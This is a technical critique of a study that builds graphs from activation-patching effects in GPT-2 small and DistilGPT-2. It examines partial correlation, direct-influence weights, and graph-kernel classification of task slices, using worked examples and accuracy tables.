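Two nodes can have correlated effects without any connection between them. In this invented table, C is a common cause, and the effects of A and B each equal the effect of C plus some variation of their own.

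| Prompt | C | A | B | A − C | B − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 1 | −1 |

The correlation between A and B is 0.80, so a co-influence graph would join them with a strong edge. Partial correlation first removes the part of A and B that the other nodes predict. The last two columns show what is left, and their correlation is 0, so the edge disappears. The edge between A and C shrinks from 0.89 to 0.67 but remains.

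Two nodes' effects can also be correlated because of a common cause that isn't a node, such as the gap between the clean and corrupted logits. When the gap is larger, there is more to restore. Suppose the gap is 4, 6 and 8 on three prompts, and that patching u always restores a quarter of it and patching v always restores half. The effects are then 1, 1.5 and 2 for u, and 2, 3 and 4 for v, which are perfectly correlated even if neither node affects the other. Partial correlation removes this correlation only to the extent that the effects of other nodes in the table vary with the gap.

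Partial correlation can also create edges. Suppose the effects of A and B are independent with equal variance, and the effect of C is their sum plus independent noise of the same variance as A. A and B have a correlation of 0, but their partial correlation given C is −0.5, because once we know C, a high value of A makes a low value of B more likely. *Discordant attributes of structural and functional brain connectivity* describes this problem, known as Berkson's paradox, in networks of brain regions. It could easily arise in a transformer, where later nodes in the residual stream combine the outputs of many earlier ones.

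### Fewer prompts than nodes

Partial correlation needs more prompts than nodes. With only four prompts, the patch effects of any three nodes typically account for all the variation in a fourth node's. Each node's effects are then an exact linear combination of the others', so no variation is left to correlate, and the covariance matrix has no inverse.

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri have 120 nodes but only 100 prompts per slice. They make many graphs per slice, each from a bootstrap sample three quarters the size of the available pool of prompts. Even if the pool included all 100 prompts, a sample would contain only about 53 different ones on average.

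Their remedy is a ridge term, a positive number λ added to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix. This changes the matrix in the same way as adding independent noise to every node, and it guarantees that the matrix has an inverse. But it also weakens the correction for common causes. In the table above, where the variances are 4 and 5, setting λ = 1 raises the partial correlation between A and B from 0 to 0.29, because the noisier C no longer accounts for everything A and B share.

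Even when an inverse exists, partial correlations vary more from sample to sample than ordinary correlations unless observations greatly outnumber nodes, according to *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023). Brain imaging has the same problem. In *Regularized partial correlation provides reliable functional connectivity estimates*, Peterson, Sanchez-Romero and colleagues (2025) compared scans of the same people from different sessions and found that similar penalties made partial correlations much more repeatable. They chose the penalty strength by how well the resulting network predicted held-out data. They recommend graphical lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the entries in the inverse matrix and sets weak ones to exactly zero. A ridge penalty rarely does that, so a graph built with it needs a separate rule for dropping edges.

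### What the direct-influence formula measures

Simple cases cast doubt on Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri's interpretation of a large positive direct-influence weight as a sign that v mediates part of u's effect. The table below uses invented numbers. Its last column is the effect that u has through v, which a measure of mediation should equal.

| Arrangement | E(u) | E(v) | E(u,v) | E(u,v) − E(u) | Effect of u through v |
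|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: u → v → output | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| u and another node feed v | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| u and v act independently | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Output needs both u and v | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The formula measures how much restoring v adds once u has been restored and v has responded. It adds little when v gets most of its information from u. In a pure chain, restoring u already gives v its clean value, so restoring v as well changes nothing and the weight is 0, even though v mediates the whole effect. If u and v act independently, the weight is v's own effect, even though none of u's effect passes through v.

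Interactions between heads can have a similar effect. Subtracting the first head's effect from the joint effect leaves the second head's own effect plus any interaction between the two. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan et al.) measured this interaction for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head with a duplicate token, induction or previous token head. Every interaction was negative, ranging from −0.503 to −0.004. So in the best-known circuit, a noising version of the direct-influence weight would be lower than the second head's own effect wherever one of these heads depends on another.

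The residual stream makes the problem worse. Let v be the stream at the last position after the final layer. It alone determines the output, so restoring v restores the clean logit whatever happens to u. The weight from u to v is therefore the gap between the clean and corrupted logits minus E(u), which is largest when u has no effect or a harmful one.

A different experiment measures the last column of the table by restoring u in a corrupted run, saving the value that v takes in response, and then setting only v to that value in a new corrupted run. This restores the full effect of 3 in the chain and has no effect when the parts are independent. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the noising version on attention heads, under the name total-effect path patching. Unlike Wang and colleagues' path patching, this method lets the components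 between the two heads respond, so it includes indirect routes from the first head to the second.

This would take no more runs than measuring direct influence. Calculating E(u) already requires the runs that restore u alone, and each of those runs provides the saved values for every v. Each pair then needs one further run, the same as for E(u,v).

### Directions and the top five edges

Correlation has no direction, so the researchers assign one by rule. Edges run from earlier layers to later ones and, within a layer, from earlier token positions to later ones. Because an arrow's direction in a correlation graph comes from this rule, it is not evidence about which node influences the other.

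The rule also allows many edges that cannot carry influence. Information in GPT-2 never moves to an earlier token position, and it moves to a later position only through an attention head in a later layer. Of the 7,140 allowed pairs among 120 nodes, 2,970 lead to a later layer but an earlier position, and 540 join two positions in the same layer. The remaining 3,630 pairs, or 51%, could carry influence.

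Each node then keeps its five outgoing edges with the largest absolute weights, along with their signs, so a strong negative correlation can be kept over a weaker positive one. The last five nodes in the ordering have fewer than five possible targets, so a full graph has 585 edges, about 8% of the allowed pairs.

Keeping a fixed number of edges per node makes graphs easy to compare, but it hides differences in how strongly nodes are related. If the number is five, a node whose highest correlation is 0.1 keeps as many edges as a node with twenty correlations above 0.9. Those twenty correlations are nearly equal, so which five edges are kept may depend on the sample of prompts, as it does for edges near the cut-off in circuit discovery.

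### Checking selected edges with paired patches

Since patching every pair would have taken too much compute, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri checked a sample. On the ABBA and second-subject slices, they selected edges using half of the prompts and tested 50 edges from each of four groups on the other half: the top edges by co-influence, the top edges by partial correlation, random edges, and edges with low co-influence.

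The main score, activation influence, measures how strongly patching u changes the activation at v. The table also shows an output-level mediation score and the number of edges whose influence was significant after correction for multiple tests. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Edges | Activation influence | Significant | Output-level mediation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top co-influence | 0.373 ± 0.059 | 50 of 50 | 0.018 ± 0.027 |
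| Top partial correlation | 0.305 ± 0.187 | 45 of 50 | 0.053 ± 0.178 |
| Random | 0.122 ± 0.253 | 29 of 50 | 0.073 ± 0.716 |
| Low co-influence | 0.102 ± 0.153 | 33 of 50 | 0.112 ± 0.454 |

Patching node u changes node v about three times as much for the selected edges as for the others, so correlated patch effects help find pairs in which one node affects the other.

The strength of this result depends on which random edges were used for comparison. If they were drawn evenly from all allowed pairs, about half could not carry any influence, which would lower their average considerably. The residual stream also carries its contents from layer to layer at the same position, so patching it in layer 9 will almost inevitably change it in layer 11. In a smaller test of ten edges, all ten were significant, and the top ones were mostly at the last token position in layers 9 to 11. A stricter test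 would compare the selected edges with random ones that span the same number of layers and the same positions.

Output-level mediation was no higher for the selected edges. If anything, it was lower, but it varied so much within the other groups that the differences mean little. The score is also hard to interpret. It is the restoration from patching both nodes minus the restoration from patching v alone. It is 0 in both arrangements above where u acts only through v, and 3, u's own effect, for the independent parts. We would expect a low score if v mediated all of u's effect, but also if u had no effect on the output. To tell these apart, we need to measure the effect of patching u alone or run the path-patching experiment above.

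### How these graphs differ from circuits

An edge in a patch-effect graph is a statistic about two positions in the residual stream, whereas an edge in a circuit is a connection in the model. Many heads and MLPs may lie between the two positions, or none, so there is no single connection to cut, and the graph cannot be run by itself.

EAP and similar methods average an edge's effect over the prompts, while a co-influence graph uses correlation, which subtracts the average and keeps only the variation around it. Two nodes with effects near 0.01 can have as strong a co-influence edge as two nodes with effects near 5. An important node whose effect is the same on every prompt has no meaningful correlation with any other node.

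Correlations can differ greatly from the model's connections. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports such a difference between two graphs of the attention heads in GPT-2 small. One graph uses only the size of the virtual weights between an earlier head and a later one. The other uses the correlation between the sizes of the heads' outputs over 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, after adjusting for the size of the residual stream.

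Across pairs of heads in different layers, the two measures had a correlation of −0.03. The correlation was 0.20 within both the middle third and the last third of the layers, so the measures are somewhat related once depth is taken into account. However, strong weights show only that one head could influence another, and these correlations are between activations rather than patch effects.

Li and colleagues divided the correlation graph into communities of heads that tend to be active together, without using any IOI prompts. Of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, 81% fell into the community that held most of the heads with the same role, compared with 70% in a model with random weights. Without the adjustment for the residual stream, the figure was 85%. Heads with the same role often work in parallel, as the name movers do, so a correlation graph may be more useful for grouping similar components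 than for tracing how information moves between them.

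## Can graph kernels tell which behaviour a graph came from?

If patch-effect graphs reflect how a model performs a task, a classifier should be able to tell which slice an unlabelled graph came from. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri tested this with graph kernels. On their main pair of IOI slices, a classifier using the best graph features identified the slice every time, but so did one using a few simple facts about the wording of the prompts.

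### Kernels and support vector machines

A kernel is a function that takes two objects and returns a number measuring how similar they are. Each object must have a vector representation such that the kernel equals the inner product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, the inner product of (1, 2) and (3, 1) is 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5.

Chemists use graph kernels to compare molecules. *Weisfeiler-Lehman Graph Kernels* (Shervashidze, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of predicting whether a new compound causes mutations, on the assumption that molecules with similar structures behave similarly. Requiring two graphs to be identical would be too strict, so graph kernels compare smaller patterns within them.

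A support vector machine uses these similarities to classify. If each graph is a point in space, the machine looks for the boundary that separates the two classes with the widest possible gap. It assigns a new graph G to a class by the sign of

score(G) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(Gᵢ, G) + b

Here k is the kernel, yᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on the class of training graph Gᵢ, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant b. Only the "support vectors", the training graphs nearest the boundary or on the wrong side of it, get a weight above zero. *A review on machine learning approaches and trends in drug discovery* describes the technique as one of the most widely used, especially in bioinformatics.

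Using the plain inner product as the kernel gives a flat boundary. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri also tried the RBF kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which allows curved boundaries. Its value is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

### Turning a graph into numbers

The choice of vector determines which differences between graphs the classifier can use. In an invented example, two graphs both have nodes A, B and C. The first has an edge between A and B and another between B and C. The second has only the edge between A and B.

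In each round, the Weisfeiler-Lehman method gives every node a new label that stands for its old label together with its neighbours' old labels. Nodes with the same combination get the same new label, even if they are in different graphs. The table shows two rounds, with each node's own label before the semicolon and its neighbours' labels after it.

| Node | Start | Round 1, first graph | Round 1, second graph | Round 2, first graph | Round 2, second graph |
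|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1; 2) → 4 | (1; 2) → 4 | (4; 5) → 9 | (4; 6) → 10 |
| B | 2 | (2; 1, 3) → 5 | (2; 1) → 6 | (5; 4, 7) → 11 | (6; 4) → 12 |
| C | 3 | (3; 2) → 7 | (3; none) → 8 | (7; 5) → 13 | (8; none) → 14 |

Each graph's vector counts how often each of the 14 labels occurs in that graph. The two graphs share three labels at the start, one after the first round and none after the second, so the kernel gives 3 + 1 + 0 = 4. Comparing the first graph with itself gives 9. A has the same single edge in both graphs, but its label differs after the second round because its neighbour B has different neighbours.

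*Message Passing Graph Kernels* (2018) criticises this rigidity because a small change to the edges can produce completely different labels. The problem is worse in patch-effect graphs. Many atoms in a molecule start with the same label, such as carbon, but each node in a patch-effect graph is labelled with its own layer and token position. Later labels can therefore match between two graphs only at the same node, and only if all its neighbours and the signs of its edges match too. The graphs for the two main slices produced about 18,500 different labels. If all the graphs in each slice had been identical, the two slices would have needed at most 240 labels per round.

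Graphlet features count small patterns in a graph. *Efficient graphlet kernels for large graph comparison* (Shervashidze, Vishwanathan and colleagues, 2009) sorts every group of three, four or five nodes by how they are connected and counts each type. Three nodes can have zero, one, two or three undirected edges, so there are four types. The first invented graph has one three-node group with two edges, which gives (0, 0, 1, 0), and the second has one with one edge, which gives (0, 1, 0, 0). The patch-effect study counts directed three-node patterns and gets 38 numbers.

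Spectral features come from the eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix calculated from its connections. The eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 2 for the first invented graph and 0, 0 and 2 for the second. The number of zeros equals the number of separate pieces in the graph. For a patch-effect graph, the eigenvalues and some statistics about the eigenvectors give 96 numbers in total.

Neither graphlets nor eigenvalues depend on which node is which. If a group of edges moved from layers 3–5 to layers 9–11 but kept its shape, these features could stay the same.

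Edge slots keep the location of every edge by giving each possible edge a fixed place in the vector. That place holds the edge's weight, its sign, or 1 if the edge is present. With slots for AB, AC and BC, the two invented graphs become (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), so losing an edge changes only one number. With 120 nodes there are 120 × 119 = 14,280 slots, and half are always empty because edges can run in only one direction. A shorter version uses a hash function to assign the slots to 1,024 places and adds up the values that share a place.

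### The main experiment

The main comparison is between the name swap and ABBA corruptions in GPT-2 small. The graphs are co-influence graphs, whose edges are correlations between patch effects. For each slice, the researchers generated 100 pairs of prompts and kept separate pools for training and testing. They then made 32 training graphs and 32 test graphs per slice, each from a bootstrap sample three quarters the size of its pool. They did this with three random seeds, which gave 192 test graphs in total.

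The table shows the average accuracy. Guessing would give 0.500.

| Input to the classifier | Numbers per example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Edge slots, signs only | 14,280 | 1.000 |
| Edge slots, hashed signs | 1,024 | 0.995 |
| Weisfeiler-Lehman labels | about 18,500 | 0.912 |
| Graphlets | 38 | 0.760 |
| Graph neural network | 32 | 0.609 |
| Spectral features | 96 | 0.500 |
| Edge slots after shuffling the edges | 14,280 | 0.505 |
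| *Without a graph:* | | |
| Prompt wording | 6 | 1.000 |
| Raw patch effects | 120 | 1.000 |
| Nodes with the largest effects | varies | 0.992 |

Features that keep the location of each edge did best. Weisfeiler-Lehman labels keep track of the nodes, but using them misclassified 17 of the 192 graphs, perhaps because the labels are too rigid. With the RBF kernel, their accuracy fell to 0.615. If most labels occur in only a few graphs, all the graphs are about equally far apart, so a distance-based kernel has difficulty distinguishing them. Spectral features scored exactly 0.500 with every seed, the same as putting all the graphs in one class.

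The graph neural network learned its 32 features instead of computing them by a fixed rule. It had only 64 training graphs per seed, so its low score is weak evidence of how well such networks could do with more data.

The rigidity of Weisfeiler-Lehman labels may also explain why they fell to 0.552 on partial correlation graphs from the same two slices, while signed edge slots still reached 0.990. Partial correlations are noisy when there are fewer prompts than nodes, so a few of a node's five outgoing edges may change from sample to sample. When they do, the node's label changes even though most of its edge slots stay the same.

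### Controls without a graph

The edge shuffle gives every edge a random new target but keeps its weight. Accuracy then drops to chance, so the classifier depends on where the edges are. But the shuffle also destroys information about which nodes matter, so the drop doesn't show that the relations between nodes add anything beyond that information.

A second control keeps the edges in place but shuffles their weights. This lowered the accuracy of weighted edge slots from 0.969 to 0.519, which is surprising because edge slots that record only whether an edge is present scored 0.990. The two results are hard to reconcile unless positive and negative weights nearly cancel out, so that one can no longer tell from the shuffled weights where the edges are.

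Six simple features of the prompts were enough to tell the slices apart perfectly without a graph, because the two corruptions leave different numbers of each name. The raw patch effects, with one number per node and no correlations, were also enough. So the experiment gives no reason to think the graph contains anything about the slice that wasn't already in the patch effects.

*A Fair Comparison of Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* (2019) found that, on three collections of proteins, none of the graph networks it tested beat a baseline that ignored the graph's structure. Two of these, D&D and ENZYMES, had also served as benchmarks for the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernels.

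### The balanced pair

To remove the wording cue, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri compared ABBA with the second-subject swap, whose corrupted prompts have the same name counts.

Accuracy fell to 0.550 with the wording features but was 1.000 with signed edge slots, Weisfeiler-Lehman labels and raw patch effects. The result was the same without the rule that gives edges a direction, and with different numbers and sizes of bootstrap samples. This is the study's best evidence that the graphs contain information beyond word counts.

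However, the six features don't capture every difference in wording. The prompt still begins with the clean prompt's answer after the second-subject swap, but it begins with the other name after ABBA. A classifier that compared the first word with the clean prompt's answer could separate these two slices perfectly.

The corruptions also produce clearly different patch effects. In the second-subject slice, patching any position before the changed word has no effect, while ABBA changes the prompt starting from its first word. A classifier could recognise the slice from this difference without any information about how GPT-2 handles names. This probably explains why spectral features and graphlets, which did much worse on the first pair, also reached 1.000 here. If more than half of the nodes have constant effects, the graph is likely to have an unusual shape.

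Prompt length may be another cue, because the heatmaps show 11 token positions for ABBA and 10 for the second-subject swap. The classification graphs for GPT-2 small have only 10 positions. The graphs for DistilGPT-2, a smaller model with six layers, also come from the name swap and ABBA slices, but they have 66 nodes, or 11 positions per layer. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri do not explain how they aligned prompts of different lengths.

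If the researchers kept the first 10 positions of every prompt, the ABBA graphs would lose the final token, where the model makes its prediction, and the second-subject graphs would keep it. Restoring the last layer at that token always restores the whole clean output, so the node in column 10 would behave very differently in the two slices. Dropping the first position instead would align the ends of the prompts but could shift some of the earlier words. The perfect score on the balanced pair could therefore partly reflect misaligned columns. The researchers plan to publish their code, which should show which positions they kept.

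### Four slices

Two further tests used four slices each, so guessing would give 0.25. One combined the two balanced IOI slices with two slices of repeated-token prompts, which test induction at different positions. The other replaced the second-subject slice with a greater-than slice. These tests used only eight graphs per slice for each seed.

| Input to the classifier | IOI and induction | IOI, greater-than and induction |
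|---|---|---|
| Edge slots, signs only | 0.750 | 0.729 |
| Edge slots, weighted | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Weisfeiler-Lehman labels | 0.708 | 0.594 |
| Raw patch effects | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| Prompt wording | 0.500 | 0.763 |
| Edge slots after shuffling the edges | 0.257 | 0.250 |

The weighted edge slots scored exactly 0.750 with every seed in both tests. A classifier would get this score if it identified two slices perfectly and could not tell the other two apart. It more likely made the same mistakes each time than scattered errors, since random guesses within a pair would vary from run to run. The confused pair is most likely the two induction slices, because they appear in both tests and the classifier had no trouble separating the two IOI slices on their own. A confusion matrix would show whether this is correct.

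The wording scores fit this interpretation too. In the first test, the task could be identified from the wording but the slice within it could not, which gives a score of 0.5. In the second, the IOI and greater-than slices could be identified from the wording, and guessing between the two induction slices brings the score to about 0.75.

These tests are more useful than the two-slice ones because the raw patch effects do not reach 1.000, so a graph could have beaten them. None did, and in the second test, six features of the wording did at least as well as any graph.

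The raw effects may even have been based on less data than the graphs. An average over three runs with 32 test graphs each can be 0.750 or 0.760, but not the 0.758 reported for the raw effects. The researchers may therefore have scored the raw effects on individual prompts rather than on bootstrap samples. If so, the patch effects from a single prompt identify the slice about as well as a graph that summarises many prompts.

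### A smaller model and more prompts

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri also repeated the name swap and ABBA comparison in DistilGPT-2, and in GPT-2 small with 500 prompts per slice instead of 100.

| Features | GPT-2 small, 100 prompts | GPT-2 small, 500 prompts | DistilGPT-2, 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge slots, signs only | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weisfeiler-Lehman labels | 0.912 | 1.000 | 0.688 |
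| Graphlets | 0.760 | 0.995 | 0.672 |
| Spectral features | 0.500 | 0.912 | 0.552 |

The poor results for graph shape at 100 prompts were therefore at least partly due to noise. With more prompts, the correlations are more precise and the same edges survive the cut-off more often. This helps features that depend on larger patterns. However, the 500-prompt run used a single seed, and the behaviours in this pair of slices can be identified from the wording.

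In DistilGPT-2, the raw patch effects again scored 1.000. Because the researchers trained a separate classifier for each model, the results show that the method works on both models, but not that their graphs are similar.

### Many graphs, two slices

All 192 graphs in the test set come from the same two slices, so they are not independent observations. Treating them as if they were would be pseudoreplication, as Lazic (2010) defines it in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*. *Methodological issues when using face prototypes* gives the example of someone who tests whether men and women differ in height by measuring one man six times and one woman six times. This gives twelve measurements but only two independent observations, and having 200 people repeat the measurements would not add to that number.

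The classification experiment makes this mistake if one concludes from it that graphs from the same task resemble each other more than graphs from different tasks. For that question, each slice is one observation, however many bootstrap graphs it produces. The experiment does show that the difference between the two slices extends to other prompts made from the same templates, because the test prompts are new. The researchers acknowledge that their accuracies do not measure generalisation to other circuits.

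Two studies of attribution graphs avoid much of this problem by making a separate graph for each answer or reasoning step. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, trained a classifier to detect errors in Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning steps. On arithmetic it reached an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the best method that did not use a graph. On a set of school maths problems, the scores were 0.70 and 0.63.

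The classifier did not transfer well. After training on arithmetic, it scored 0.57 on the school problems, worse than the best method without a graph. The graph's shape also contributed little. On arithmetic, removing the features that describe connections lowered the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing those that describe individual nodes lowered it to 0.88.

Graph shape was more informative in the other study. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 right and 500 wrong answers from Llama-3 8B on each of three question-answering datasets that required combining facts from several retrieved passages. Graphs for right answers had longer paths, more connections and fewer groups of three unconnected nodes. In graphs for wrong answers, more of the influence passed through a single node. Qwen-3 8B showed similar differences. The nodes in these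 graphs are tokens, so a difference in length between right and wrong answers could affect most of these measures and would be worth checking.

### The case for the graphs, and a better test

Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri accept that raw patch effects are a strong baseline. They argue that graphs are still useful because they compress the effects into a structured form and point to particular edges that researchers can check.

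A slice's graph has 585 edges, far fewer than the 12,000 numbers in its full table of patch effects but more than the 120 numbers, one per node, that were enough for the raw-effect classifier. The gap between raw effects and edge slots widens in larger models. With 1,200 nodes there would be 1,200 raw effects and about 1.4 million edge slots, though the hashed version would still have 1,024 numbers.

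The argument about checking edges is stronger. You can't tell from a list of node effects which pairs of nodes to patch together, whereas the correlations did identify pairs in which patching one node strongly changed the other. Zhao and colleagues followed such a lead in one problem, where Llama multiplied before finishing the addition inside the brackets. The classifier flagged the step, and they traced the error to a feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model did the steps in the right order. A graph can be useful in this way even if it doesn't beat a simpler classifier.

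Researchers would need many more slices to find out whether the graphs can identify a behaviour. With eight tasks and five corruptions of each, for example, they could train a classifier on four corruptions per task and test whether it assigns graphs from the fifth to the right task. Holding out each corruption in turn would give 40 observations, one per slice. The prompts should all have the same length, and the corruptions should change the same token positions in every task. Some tasks should also share their vocabulary, so that wording alone can't identify them.

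The same test should be run on the raw patch effects. If adding the graph to them improved accuracy on held-out slices, that would show that the relations between nodes contain information that the individual effects lack. The researchers' plans include larger balanced sets of tasks and complete direct-influence graphs.

Models with planted circuits would allow a more direct test of whether similar graphs mean similar mechanisms. Many InterpBench models share a circuit, so one could check whether their graphs are more alike than those of models with different circuits. One could also train a single model to follow two rules and change only the token in the prompt that selects the rule. A kernel that tracks mechanisms should score the graphs for the two rules as different, and should score graphs for the same rule as similar even when their prompts share no words.
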